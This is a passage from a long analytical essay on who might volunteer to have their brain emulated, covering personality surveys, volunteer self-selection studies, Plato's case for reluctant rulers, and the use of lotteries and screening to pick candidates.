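Laakasuo told Dolan (2021), in the interview *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that most transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits) are probably utilitarians, and that selfish people may use utilitarian arguments as cover. Some surely would, but if a generous argument for uploading counts as a sign of hidden selfishness, no volunteer could say anything in their own favour. Laakasuo also pointed out that the survey was not about transhumanists. They would probably be among the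 first to volunteer, and the correlation between Machiavellianism and approval might be quite different among them.

### Science fiction, religion and the fear of death

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues had earlier looked for other reasons people approve or disapprove of mind uploading, in four studies with 952 people in total. They ran a pilot survey of Americans, two experiments in a public library in Espoo, Finland, and an online survey of Finnish students, and published the results in 2018 as *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*.

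In all four, people who liked science fiction approved more, and people who cared about moral purity approved less. Older people tended to disapprove. Religious people disapproved more in the American sample, but in Finland the effect of religion disappeared once the researchers controlled for other moral attitudes. Participants judged the scientist much the same whether his mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and whether his old heart kept beating afterwards.

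The first library experiment provides some evidence against the worry. Its 160 participants filled in a personality questionnaire, and none of the six dimensions it measured, including honesty-humility, predicted approval. Participants also rated how much they cared about ten basic values, including power, and only attachment to tradition predicted approval. However, a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.18 more than a third of the time.

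Science fiction may also explain part of the Machiavellian result. Men and women in the library studies gave different answers, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much science fiction they consumed. Men were probably more approving, and they also tend to score higher on dark traits, so some of the 0.18 correlation may come from men's reading habits. If so, a project that recruited equal numbers of men and women might get a slightly less Machiavellian pool than the correlation suggests. The 2021 study left science fiction and religion out of its model because including them would have required a much larger sample.

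In the second library experiment, which had 221 participants, people with a greater fear of death were more approving. The effect was small, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers added sexual disgust to the analysis.

Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemned suicide approved of uploading more, and conclude that the public sees uploading as a way to extend life rather than end it. But their description of the scale implies the opposite. They write that high scores mean accepting suicide, and people with high scores tended to approve of uploading more. If that description is right, people who approve of uploading are more accepting of ending a life, perhaps including their own, which matters for a procedure that destroys the original brain.

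Beliefs about the afterlife had a clearer effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who were sure that nothing follows death rated Henry's decision 4.58 on average, compared with 4.21 among people who were unsure and 3.91 among people who believed in some kind of afterlife. Within each group, those who felt that their lives mattered in the wider universe approved less. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that such people expect to leave something behind and so have less need to live on in a computer. They describe this whole analysis as exploratory.

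If approval of brain emulation predicts volunteering for it, the volunteers would be young, secular, fond of science fiction and somewhat more afraid of dying than other people. None of these traits makes a person unfit for power. The feeling that one's life does not matter is harder to interpret, because it might make a volunteer humble or desperate to matter.

### Asking people about themselves

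Two surveys have asked people whether they would be uploaded themselves. The more careful one, *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024), recruited 128 people through Prolific and showed them a website about two fictional uploads, with clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. Afterwards, 38 percent said they would upload if their body were dying, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 participants in a 2020 online survey. The samples are small, so the difference could be due to chance, and an hour of stories about uploading may also have changed some people's minds.

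Participants also picked the three most appealing things about uploading from a list of thirteen. Being there for loved ones after death came first by a wide margin, followed by greater happiness and freedom from pain. Enhanced mental abilities received only about 4 percent of the points. This suggests that most people who would agree to uploading want more time with their families. But the list did not include influence or control over others, and few people would admit in a survey to wanting either. Thornton and colleagues did not measure personality, so their data can't show whether the willing 38 percent were more callous than the rest.

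Preserving corrupt or evil minds came eighth on a matching list of thirteen dangers. Participants worried far more about someone torturing an uploaded mind than about an uploaded mind harming others.

The other survey suggests a different kind of selection, by wealth. *Wealthy Americans will go to the extreme to live longer* (Mikhail, 2023) describes a poll of more than 3,000 Americans by a consulting company and a venture capital firm. In households with incomes above $250,000, 41 percent of people said they would download their brain onto a computer to live forever, compared with 19 percent in households with incomes below $50,000. Rich people were also about twice as willing as poor people to take risky medicines for chronic illness and to edit their future children's genes, so the gap probably isn't specific to uploading.

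The question promised eternal life and, as Mikhail reports it, did not mention that the original brain might be destroyed. Even so, the roughly two-to-one difference in willingness is larger than any difference the personality surveys found, and the price of an early scan would widen it. The first candidates might therefore stand out more for their wealth than for dark traits.

### Volunteers for prison, for infection and for surgery

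Psychologists have compared people who volunteered for some other alarming things with people who did not. The best-known comparison concerns the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971. Philip Zimbardo and colleagues advertised for male students to take part in "a psychological study of prison life" and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. They stopped the experiment after six days because guards were abusing prisoners. Zimbardo concluded that a bad situation can make good people cruel.

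In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, an early version of *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland asked whether the experiment's advertisement had attracted unusual people. They placed nearly the same advertisement, offering $70 a day, in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee. Other newspapers carried a version without the words "of prison life". After removing applicants who reported mental health problems, criminal records or repeated antisocial behaviour, they had 30 applicants for the prison study and 61 for the study advertised without those words.

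The advertisement for the prison study differed from the other by three words, and its applicants scored higher than the other applicants on aggression, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and the belief that superior groups should dominate inferior ones. They scored lower on empathy and altruism. The gap was largest for aggression, at 0.68 points on a five-point scale, and the gap for empathy was 0.25.

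As a group, though, the prison applicants scored near the middle of most of the scales. When Carnahan and McFarland used the seven traits to guess which advertisement each man had answered, they were right about 57 of the 61 ordinary applicants but only 16 of the 30 prison applicants. The other 14 prison applicants resembled the ordinary applicants on those traits.

One alternative explanation is that the men adjusted their answers to seem suitable for a prison. Carnahan and McFarland checked this by asking other students to fill in the questionnaire as if they were applying for one study or the other. The students' answers did not differ between the two, although most of these students were women. The order of recruitment is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The prison advertisement drew so few replies that Carnahan and McFarland ran it again at two universities where the ordinary advertisement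 had already appeared, and 12 of the 30 prison applicants came from there. The men at those universities who were keen on any kind of research may already have applied to the ordinary study.

The slow response suggests that the words "of prison life" worked mainly by putting people off, and that gentler people were more easily put off than others. A frightening description of brain emulation might skew the pool of volunteers in the same way, even if it gave cruel people no extra reason to apply.

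Craig Haney and Zimbardo, who had run the Stanford experiment together, published a critique in 2009. The main defence of their original conclusion is that they picked the 24 most stable of 75 applicants and then randomly chose which of them became guards. Random assignment explains why guards and prisoners did not differ in character initially, but it is not evidence that either group resembled the public, because all 24 had answered the same advertisement. Carnahan and McFarland noticed that the Stanford participants averaged 4.57 on a scale of authoritarianism, while the 2,099 people its designers tested averaged 3.78. A group of inmates at San Quentin prison had averaged 4.73.

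McFarland and Carnahan (2009) replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* that they valued the Stanford experiment but that it neglected how people come to be in a situation. Nobody can now establish how much self-selection contributed to the cruelty in 1971. For emulation, the more important finding is that an advertisement can shift the character of applicants, though this finding is based on a small sample of 30 men.

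Carnahan and McFarland also suggested that people with similar characters tend to seek out the same places and, as The Psychologist reports their argument, may weaken one another's restraint once there. The same might happen in a team of emulations of people who had all answered the same call for volunteers.

Selection can just as easily favor people with good traits. Carnahan and McFarland's own review of earlier research cites a finding that students high in empathy were especially likely to volunteer for an agency where they would meet people in need. People who tutored poor children without pay scored higher on social responsibility than those who did not. Thrill-seekers volunteered more than others for experiments that sounded exciting, but not for dull ones.

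The clearest cases involve physical danger, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, where the donor has an operation they do not need and gets no reward. In 2014 the psychologist Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 such donors with 20 other people. The donors' brains reacted more strongly to pictures of frightened faces, and their right amygdala, which helps people recognise fear, was larger on average. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the opposite pattern.

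Marsh and colleagues later studied people who had volunteered to be infected with the coronavirus to speed up vaccine research. These volunteers were more altruistic than the comparison group. Much of that evidence is self-reported, whereas donating a kidney to a stranger is an act that requires sacrifice.

Willingness to take a frightening risk is therefore not a bad sign in itself. Who gains seems to matter. Kidney donors and infection volunteers bear the risk while other people get the benefit, so a selfish person has little reason to join them. The first person to be emulated would, much like an infection volunteer, take a risk that helps others, since they would be quite likely to die in a failed experiment that benefited later patients. But if the emulation worked, that person might gain more than anyone in history. Recruiters who stressed the danger and the benefit to others would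 probably attract different people from recruiters who promised immortality.

### How the procedure would change the pool

Who volunteers would also depend on the method of scanning. If the scan destroys the brain, a healthy volunteer would have to give up the life they already have, so most people who accept will be dying or confident that the program would really be them. Few people have that confidence. In Thornton and colleagues' survey, only 28 percent said they would accept surviving as a copy, and most participants had noticeable worries that an upload would not truly be them.

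A harmless scan would attract other people. Someone curious could try it and go home afterward. An ambitious executive could have copies working in several offices while still running the company in person. Such people would not need a view on whether a person survives as an emulation, because the original would still be alive.

An invented example shows how this could affect the character of the volunteers. Suppose that 1 percent of a population of a million are dying, and that a fifth of them would accept a destructive scan, as would one in a thousand of everyone else. The pool would then contain 2,000 dying people and 990 healthy ones. Suppose also that callousness is unrelated to dying and to which dying people volunteer, but correlates at 0.3 with eagerness to volunteer among the healthy. About 8.5 percent of the healthy volunteers would come from the most callous 1 percent of people,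 but only about 3.5 percent of the whole pool would, because the dying volunteers would be no more callous than the general population.

If the scan were harmless and a tenth of healthy people wanted one, healthy volunteers would outnumber dying ones by about fifty to one. They would also be much more ordinary, because a tenth of the population is far less selected than a thousandth. About 3 percent of the pool would come from the most callous 1 percent of the population. On these numbers, neither procedure gives a clearly better pool, but the destructive one attracts two very different groups, and a project could accept only the dying.

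A pool of dying volunteers would have its own problems. Some illnesses and treatments damage the brain, and an emulation might inherit that damage. People close to death may also agree to things they would otherwise refuse. And a volunteer who had no interest in power while dying might become interested after waking up healthy, fast and easy to copy.

### People who have already signed up

A few thousand people have arranged to have their brain or body preserved when they die. Most belong to cryonics organisations, which store people at very low temperatures in the hope that future technology can revive them. Many hope to have their old body repaired, not to be emulated. Members of Alcor, one of the best-known cryonics organisations, are mostly men.

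The group closest to volunteers for emulation is smaller still. In 2018 MIT Technology Review reported on Nectome, a start-up that planned to preserve the brains of terminally ill customers so well that someone might later read out their memories. The company's co-founder described the process as "100 percent fatal". Twenty-five people had paid a refundable deposit of $10,000 to join the waiting list. One of them was Sam Altman, who was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI.

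We cannot infer what such people are like from one famous name on a list of 25, and paying a refundable deposit is a much smaller commitment than going through with a fatal procedure. But the example does show that the first people to pay for preservation can include people who already have, or are about to gain, a great deal of power, as we would expect from the income gap in Mikhail's article.

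Interest in brain preservation extends well beyond the customers. *BPF's 2015 Attitudes About Brain Preservation Survey*, run by the Brain Preservation Foundation, drew 298 Mechanical Turk users who knew beforehand that it would be about brain preservation or cryonics. Nearly half were women, 23 percent were committed believers in a god, and the most common household income was between $25,000 and $50,000. Women and people on ordinary incomes seem to drop out before signing a contract. Cost is an obvious reason. Nobody has tested whether character also plays a part by giving the same personality questionnaire to people who are only interested and people who sign up.

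Unlike other volunteers, people who have their brains preserved make their choice decades before anyone could emulate them, and whoever owns the scanners when emulation is possible will decide which of them to revive. Somebody who signed up in 2018 to see the world their grandchildren will live in might receive vast power without having applied for it.

Preservation might not work. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* describes a survey in which neuroscientists' median estimate of the chance that anyone could emulate a whole brain from preserved tissue was about 40 percent, with wide disagreement. This means that half of them put the chance at 40 percent or lower, but BroBible's *Neuroscientists Think We Will Be Able To Upload Our Brain*, which gives the number of respondents as 312, misreported the result as 40 percent of neuroscientists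 predicting uploading.

Brain emulation is much further off than some psychologists in this field have suggested. Laakasuo told Dolan in 2021 that a mouse's cortex had already been uploaded, but the work his papers cite for this is a statistical model of how neurons in a mouse's cortex might connect, not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. In 2025 the American project MICrONS published a map of the actual wiring in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain is more than a million times that size, and a wiring map alone is not enough to produce a working emulation.

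In 2021, Laakasuo and colleagues described uploading as one of the most likely routes to human-level AI. AI is now far ahead of emulation, so people who mainly want power have quicker ways to pursue it than waiting for a brain scan. Those who remain interested in emulation may increasingly be people who want to avoid death.

### Whether eagerness would decide

Robin Hanson expects employers' demand, rather than volunteers' eagerness, to determine which people are emulated most. He thinks most emulations would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, because an employer who can copy the best worker has no reason to hire the second best. Those people would have to agree to be copied, so almost all of them might come from the minority who would accept surviving as a copy, which was 28 percent of respondents in Thornton and colleagues' survey.

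If he is right, the average character of the volunteers would matter less than the character of the few who are copied most. Suppose that 1,000 people are scanned, that 30 of them have some harmful trait, and that employers eventually run a million emulations. If every volunteer is copied equally, 3 percent of the emulations have the trait. If employers instead make 90 percent of the copies from ten volunteers, chosen for reasons unrelated to the trait, there is a 74 percent chance that none of the ten has it. In that case, only about 0.3 percent of the emulations have the trait. If exactly one of the ten has it, the share is over 9 percent.

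Employers would probably make few copies of impulsive people, who tend to do their jobs badly. But they could fail to screen out Machiavellian people, since bosses seem to rate them about as highly as anyone else.

Even if Hanson is right, it still matters who volunteers, because employers can copy only people who have agreed to a scan. If talented and decent people find the idea repellent, employers will choose from whoever is left. The surveys give some reason to think this could happen, since people who feel that their lives matter are among those who like uploading least. High wages for copies might persuade some of them, but a person with a full life has little use for the earnings of a copy that will outlive them.

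His argument also describes an economy that already has many emulations. The first emulation would come before that economy existed. Whoever paid for the scan would decide whose brain to use, and might pick a brilliant employee, a colleague with cancer, or themselves.

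## Reluctance, nomination and lottery

If people eager for power make worse rulers, whoever pays for the first brain scan might do better to reject volunteers and look for people who would rather not be scanned. The best-known defence of giving power to those who don't want it is in Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC.

### Plato's argument

Plato has Socrates make the argument in two passages. In the first, at section 347, Socrates answers the claim that rulers rule for their own advantage. He compares ruling to medicine. A doctor's skill benefits the patient, and the doctor earns a living from it only because somebody pays. Ruling likewise benefits the ruled, so rulers need a separate reward, which could be money, honour or a penalty for refusing. Good people will not rule for money, because they would look like hired hands if they took it openly and like thieves if they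 took it secretly. They do not crave honour either, so only the penalty can persuade them to rule. In the translation on the quotations website WIST, "the chief penalty is to be governed by someone worse".

The second passage, at 520 and 521, follows Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who mistake shadows for real things. Philosophers are the people who have climbed out into the daylight and would like to stay there. Socrates says the city must send them back down to govern. They will agree, because they are just and owe the city for their education, but they will treat office as a necessity, take turns holding it and spend most of their time on philosophy. He says the best-governed city is the one whose future rulers are least eager to rule. When people with nothing good in their own lives go into politics to get it, they fight over office, and the fighting ruins both them and the city.

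Put together, the two passages rest on five premises:

1. Ruling well benefits the ruled and costs the ruler time and trouble.
2. People who are eager to rule therefore want something else from it, such as money or honour.
3. People who rule for such things rule badly and fight each other for office.
4. Good people have a better life available and would prefer to live it.
5. Good people will still rule if they must, because it is just and because they fear worse rulers.

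The study guide Shmoop explains the second and third premises by saying that someone who is too keen on leading will be thinking mostly about themselves, and not about what other people need.

The second premise is the weakest. It assumes that nobody could be eager to rule for the sake of the ruled, but a doctor who wants to end malaria may badly want to run the health ministry because running it well would benefit other people. The second premise is also hard to reconcile with the fifth. A person who strongly fears being governed by someone worse has a reason to come forward before anybody forces them to, as the public-spirited candidates do in Bernheim and Kartik's model, but Plato's test would count that eagerness against them.

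Plato never suggests that reluctance alone makes a person fit to rule. His rulers go through decades of education and testing before they take office, and they are reluctant because they have something better to do. The popular version of the argument, that anyone who doesn't want power deserves it, also leaves out most of what he required. Other people decline power because they are lazy, ill, well paid elsewhere, indifferent to what happens to others, or aware that they would be bad at it.

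Reluctance is also too common to be very informative. Under the bell-curve model, with a correlation of 0.18 between a harmful trait and eagerness, rejecting the most eager 1 percent of a population would hardly help. About 0.98 percent of the remainder would be in the top 1 percent on the trait, compared with 1 percent of the whole population. Drawing only from the less eager half would lower the figure to about 0.6 percent, and drawing only from the least eager 1 percent, to about 0.2 percent.

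The last figure gives Plato some support, but only if the correlation holds at the bottom of the scale, where apathy may matter more than modesty. The least eager 1% are also the people most likely to refuse, and the calculation doesn't include whether they could do the job.

Reluctance may be most useful at the end of a term of office. Plato's rulers take turns, and someone who would rather be doing philosophy has little reason to stay in office when their turn ends. But emulation might change what a person wants and so end that reluctance.

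### Feigned reluctance

Reluctance is also easy to fake. In Shakespeare's *Richard III*, Richard arranges for a crowd to find him at prayer between two bishops, and refuses the crown before accepting it. Althaus and Baumann note that many dictators presented themselves, often successfully, as selfless visionaries working for the greater good. Such people could learn to say they would prefer a quiet life.

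Rewarding reluctance could therefore produce a worse pool than ignoring it would. Suppose 20 of 100 eager candidates are deceitful, as are 10 of 100 reluctant ones. Ignoring eagerness gives a pool in which 15 percent are deceitful. Rejecting everyone who is eager would reduce this to 10 percent if nobody lied about being eager. But if the 20 deceitful eager candidates pretend to be reluctant, and the 80 honest ones admit that they want the job, the rule rejects only honest people, and 30 of the remaining 120, or 25 percent, are deceitful. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever liars are better than honest people at passing the test.

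Recruiters could look for signs of reluctance that are harder to fake. Giving up power when one could have kept it is stronger evidence of reluctance than acting reluctant in an interview. Few people have had that opportunity, though, and some who resigned did so because they were about to lose power anyway.

### Open calls, nominations and appeals to duty

An open call is the simplest way to form a pool and the most exposed to self-selection. Grosch, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested how much self-selection matters in *Gender differences in dishonesty when leaders make decisions*. In the main part of their experiment, 144 students in Germany rolled a die on a computer and reported the result. They earned three euros for each point reported, except that a six paid nothing. The software recorded the real roll, so the researchers knew who had lied. The students then joined teams of three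 and could apply to make the report that would set the whole team's pay.

Among the men, 17 of the 18 who had lied for their own benefit applied, compared with 38 of the 51 who had not. Among the women, 3 of the 4 who had lied applied, compared with 50 of the 71 who had not. If the researchers had drawn leaders by lot from all the students, 15 percent of the leaders would have been people who had lied. Drawing only from the applicants would have raised this to 19 percent.

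This adverse selection is mild, and the difference among men narrowly missed statistical significance. Grosch and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in a second, online study of 156 people, where 88 percent of dishonest men wanted to lead, compared with 76 percent of other men. Applying was free in the first experiment and three quarters of the students did it, so the applicants were not a very select group. A position that attracted only one person in a hundred could produce a bigger gap.

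Another group of 118 students could not apply, and a random draw chose their leaders. These students were not noticeably more honest than those who could apply. About 32 percent misreported the roll when deciding for a team, compared with 28 percent of the other group. Everyone in both groups had to say what they would report if they became the leader, so these figures compare the two procedures, not volunteers with non-volunteers. Lying also earned the leader's teammates more money, so some students may have thought it was generous.

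Nomination seems closer to what Plato wanted, since a nominee can wait to be asked. But nominators have their own biases. In van de Wardt and colleagues' survey, people low in honesty-humility were slightly more likely to say that someone had asked them to run. Strangers also tend to pick outgoing people, which favours narcissists, so nomination by strangers might do little better than an open call. Former subordinates would probably make better nominators. Even then, an ambitious person can quietly ask friends for a nomination, and the friends can say the candidate had to be persuaded.

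An appeal to duty still lets anyone volunteer but is meant to change who does. The experiment in Pakistan, in which villagers heard that office is a way to help others, is good evidence that this can work. It would be harder with emulation, because no wording could hide that the first emulated person might become immensely powerful. Appeals to duty also attract zealots, who may feel a stronger duty than anyone else to take charge of the future.

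In a lottery, candidates don't need to want the post or impress anyone, and if everyone drawn serves, there is no self-selection.

### Leaders chosen at random

In some experiments, groups with randomly chosen leaders did better than groups with carefully chosen ones. Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998), in *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, asked small groups of Australian students to imagine being stranded somewhere inhospitable and to rank items by usefulness for survival. Groups scored better the closer their ranking was to one made by experts.

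The first experiment, described in *Perceived Random Leader Selection in Work Groups* (Marsh, 2008), had 188 participants and compared three ways of choosing a leader. Some groups were led by the person whose surname came first in the alphabet, which the researchers treated as random. Others were led by the person who scored highest on a short questionnaire about leadership skills, and the rest picked their own leader. Groups with a random leader produced better rankings than the others, although their members thought their leadership was less effective.

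The second experiment, with 167 participants, replaced the groups that picked their own leader with groups that had no leader. Groups with random leaders again performed best. When members later ranked the items alone, those who had worked under a random leader also stayed closer to their group's decision. In a third experiment, Haslam and colleagues asked people to predict the results. According to Martin (2003), who recommended the research in a letter to his colleagues, none of them predicted correctly.

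Haslam and colleagues suggest that singling out one member as superior weakens the group's sense of working together. They also cite research, which Martin quotes, showing that people striving to become leaders can be very concerned with their own advancement and inconsiderate towards the rest of the group. This second explanation fits Plato's argument but fits the experiments less well, because the leaders with the highest questionnaire scores had not striven to lead. They had answered questions about themselves and then learned that they were in charge. The experiments are therefore evidence about what happens when someone announces that one member is the best, but they provide little evidence about the character of people who volunteer.

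A later study helps to explain why groups might do better under a random leader. According to Marsh, Henningsen and colleagues found in 2004 that members were more likely to agree with a leader they believed had been chosen at random and to oppose one they believed had been chosen for ability. Groups with random leaders made better decisions when the leader's information pointed to the right answer, and worse ones when it pointed to the wrong answer. If random selection makes people less suspicious of a leader, it could weaken one of the few checks on somebody with vast power.

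*(Un)easy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown* (Ahuja, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) repeated the survival task with 119 women at a college in Delhi and also reported an advantage for random leaders. Groups ranked 15 items, and their error scores could range from 0 to 112. The average error was 82 with a random leader, 87 with a leader chosen by questionnaire and 86 with no leader.

This is weak support. Putting the fifteen items in random order would give an average error of about 75, so all three sets of groups did worse than chance. Perhaps the experts' answers did not suit the version of the task that the students received. The analysis also treated the 119 women as independent observations, although everyone in a group shared the same group score. With only seven groups of each kind, a difference of 5 points between two kinds could easily be due to chance.

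In other experiments, leaders who were elected or who volunteered did well. Ahuja and colleagues cite a 1965 study by Goldman and Fraas in which leaders chosen for their ability at the task did best and elected leaders came second. Brandts and colleagues found in 2014 that elected leaders improved their groups' results more than randomly chosen ones did. In a study by Rivas and Sutter, people contributed more to a common fund when leaders had volunteered than when the experimenters had imposed them. Leading in these games usually means contributing first and hoping that others follow, so selfish people have little reason to volunteer, and self-selection may well be an advantage.

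### Adding chance to a competition

A pure lottery selects people regardless of ability. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tested a compromise in which a competition produces a shortlist and a lottery picks the winner from it. They define hubris as the abuse of power by overconfident people. They theorize that winning a competition confirms these people's belief that they are exceptional, whereas winning a lottery reminds them that they were lucky.

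The experiment divided 864 students in Zurich into groups of six. Everyone answered 30 general-knowledge questions under a time limit. In a third of the groups the top scorer became the leader, in another third a lottery picked one of the top three, and in the rest a lottery picked from all six members. Participants then estimated how many questions they had answered correctly, and the researchers counted anyone whose estimate was too high as overconfident.

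Finally, each leader chose one of four ways to pay the group, as in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments on power. The fairest gave all six members 210 points each, worth about $23. The default gave the leader 220 and the others 190 each. Of the two selfish options, one gave the leader 270 and the others 130 each, and the second gave the leader 370 and the others 10 each. The table shows how many leaders chose a selfish option.

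| | Top scorer leads | Lottery among the top three | Lottery among all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident leaders | 11 of 28 | 3 of 25 | 6 of 17 |
| Other leaders | 4 of 20 | 10 of 23 | 8 of 31 |
| All leaders | 15 of 48 | 13 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
| Leaders' average number of correct answers | 15.5 | 12.1 | 11.8 |

Berger and colleagues emphasise the result in the first row, where only 12 percent of overconfident leaders were selfish after a lottery among the top three, compared with 39 percent after a straight competition. But the lottery did not make leaders less overconfident, since 25 of the 48 still overestimated their scores, compared with 28 of the 48 who won outright. Nor did it make leaders as a whole noticeably less selfish. Among leaders who were not overconfident, 43 percent chose selfishly after the lottery and 20 percent after the competition. The paper does not define this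 as hubris, but a selfish choice gave followers the same 10 points whether or not the leader was overconfident.

Partly random selection might still help where most candidates are overconfident. If four in five candidates were overconfident, and the rates in the table held, it would cut the share of selfish leaders from 35 to 18 percent. Such a pool is plausible, since Berger and colleagues cite research suggesting that chief executives are more narcissistic than students. But each rate comes from fewer than thirty people who made a single anonymous choice, and nobody has explained why the lottery seemed to make leaders who were not overconfident worse.

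The paper also includes a mathematical model in which the right amount of chance always beats pure competition. The model assumes that any element of chance completely removes the trigger for bad behaviour. That assumption looks too strong, given the second row of the table.

None of the participants had asked to lead. Like the Swiss experiments on power, this one is about how people behave once they are in charge. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether competitions also attract or favour overconfident people.

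### Basel and Venice

The lottery among the top three copies a procedure from the University of Basel. Until the end of the seventeenth century, powerful families interfered in the appointment of professors there. A law of 1718 required candidates to prove their qualifications to the university's governing body. If two or three were eligible, a lottery decided between them. If more were eligible, a lottery first divided the professors into three groups, each group proposed one candidate by secret vote, and a second lottery chose among the three. A family that had won over some of the professors could not know which groups they would be in, and a candidate proposed by one group still had only a one-in-three chance.

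Venice used chance differently when it chose its doge, the head of the republic. A lottery among all members of the Grand Council produced the first set of electors. Several more rounds followed, alternating between votes and lotteries, and each produced a new set of electors. The final set elected the doge by vote. The lotteries made it hard for a family to know whom to bribe or threaten, because nobody could predict who would be in the last round. The votes in between gave members a chance to keep out people they thought unfit.

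Venice used lotteries to select the electors, who then chose the doge by deliberate choice rather than by lot. This made the electors harder to corrupt while keeping the benefit of choosing a ruler deliberately. But for most of the republic's history only certain families could sit on the Grand Council, so the lotteries spread influence only within an elite.

Berger and colleagues mention that Genoa, which adopted partly random selection much later than Venice, suffered repeated civil wars between its clans while Venice remained stable for centuries. This fits Plato's warning that people who want office will fight over it. But the two cities may have differed in many other ways, and the comparison is more about keeping the peace between rivals than the character of the winners.

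### Why a lottery for emulation still ends with volunteers

A court can order people to serve on a jury, and Plato's city can compel its philosophers to govern, but it would be wrong to force anyone to have their brain scanned, especially by a method that destroys it. A lottery for emulation could therefore only choose whom to invite. Everyone who was emulated would have agreed to it, which is a form of self-selection.

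How much this matters depends on how many people say yes. Suppose the correlation between the trait and eagerness is 0.18, and the most eager 60 percent of people would accept if a lottery picked them. A person in the top 1 percent on the trait then has about a 77 percent chance of accepting, so people in that group make up about 1.3 percent (77/60) of those who accept. The table repeats the calculation for other acceptance rates.

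| Share of those invited who accept | Share of acceptors in the top 1 percent on the trait | Chance that a group of ten includes at least one such person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.0% | 10% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 12% |
| 28% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 19% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 4.0% | 34% |

A lottery improves the pool only if its invitations persuade people who would never have applied. If 60 percent of those invited accept, it removes most of the effect of self-selection. If only 1 percent accept, the result is the same as an open call that takes the most eager 1 percent of the population, and if only one in a thousand accepts, the result is worse.

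Sixty percent looks optimistic. The 28 percent in the table is the share of people in Thornton and colleagues' survey who would accept surviving as a copy, and far fewer healthy people would probably agree to a scan that destroyed the brain. Promising that the emulation could stop whenever it wanted might persuade some people who would otherwise refuse. Organisers could also offer money or apply moral pressure, but stronger incentives or pressure would make the consent less meaningful.

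The calculation assumes that accepting an invitation is as strongly linked to the trait as volunteering is, but the link could be weaker or stronger. Some people might accept out of duty because they were chosen at random, much as jurors do, which could make the pool better than the table suggests. Others might never have thought about power until they were invited and then find that they like the idea, which could make it worse.

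The Venetian approach avoids part of the problem. If a lottery chose the panel that selects candidates, its members would have to agree only to some weeks of meetings. Far more people would agree to that than to a brain scan, so the panel could be close to a random sample of the public. The panel would still have to choose among people willing to be emulated, but a rich sponsor could not simply appoint himself or a friend.

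### What a lottery gives up

Even a lottery that everyone accepted would only match the population average. Good selection could do much better. Suppose recruiters had a measure of good character that correlated at −0.3 with the harmful trait, a fairly modest link. If they took the top 1 percent on that measure, only about one in two thousand of those chosen would be in the top 1 percent on the trait, compared with one in a hundred under a lottery.

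A lottery also selects less able people. The leaders in Zurich who won outright answered about a quarter more questions correctly than those whom chance had helped. That loss might be acceptable for a seat on a large council, but it would be much harder to accept if one emulated person had to make difficult decisions about an untried technology.

### Screening the people who accept

Organisers could combine a lottery with a personality test. If 60 percent of the people invited accept, the model predicts that 130 of every 10,000 who accept will be in the top 1 percent on the trait. A test that flags 80 percent of those people and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else would flag 104 of the 130 and 987 others. Because the trait is so rare, more than nine in ten of the people flagged would not have it. But only 26 of the 8,909 people who passed would have the trait, or about 0.3 percent,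 compared with 1 percent of the population.

Faking would make the test less effective, but not useless. If people with the trait could cheat well enough to halve their chance of being caught, 78 of them would pass, making up about 0.9 percent of everyone who passed. Until somebody develops the hard-to-fool tests that Althaus and Baumann hope for, the most skilful manipulators would be the most likely to pass.

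False positives matter less here than in a criminal trial, because a person who failed the test would only miss out on an invitation they had never asked for. Organisers would still need to keep the results secret, since a leaked list of supposed psychopaths could ruin the lives of hundreds of harmless people.

If a panel then interviewed those who passed the test and picked whoever impressed it most, it would reward the charm that had helped some of them pass. Choosing among them by a second lottery, like the one that chose Basel's professors, would give a charming candidate no advantage over a shy one.
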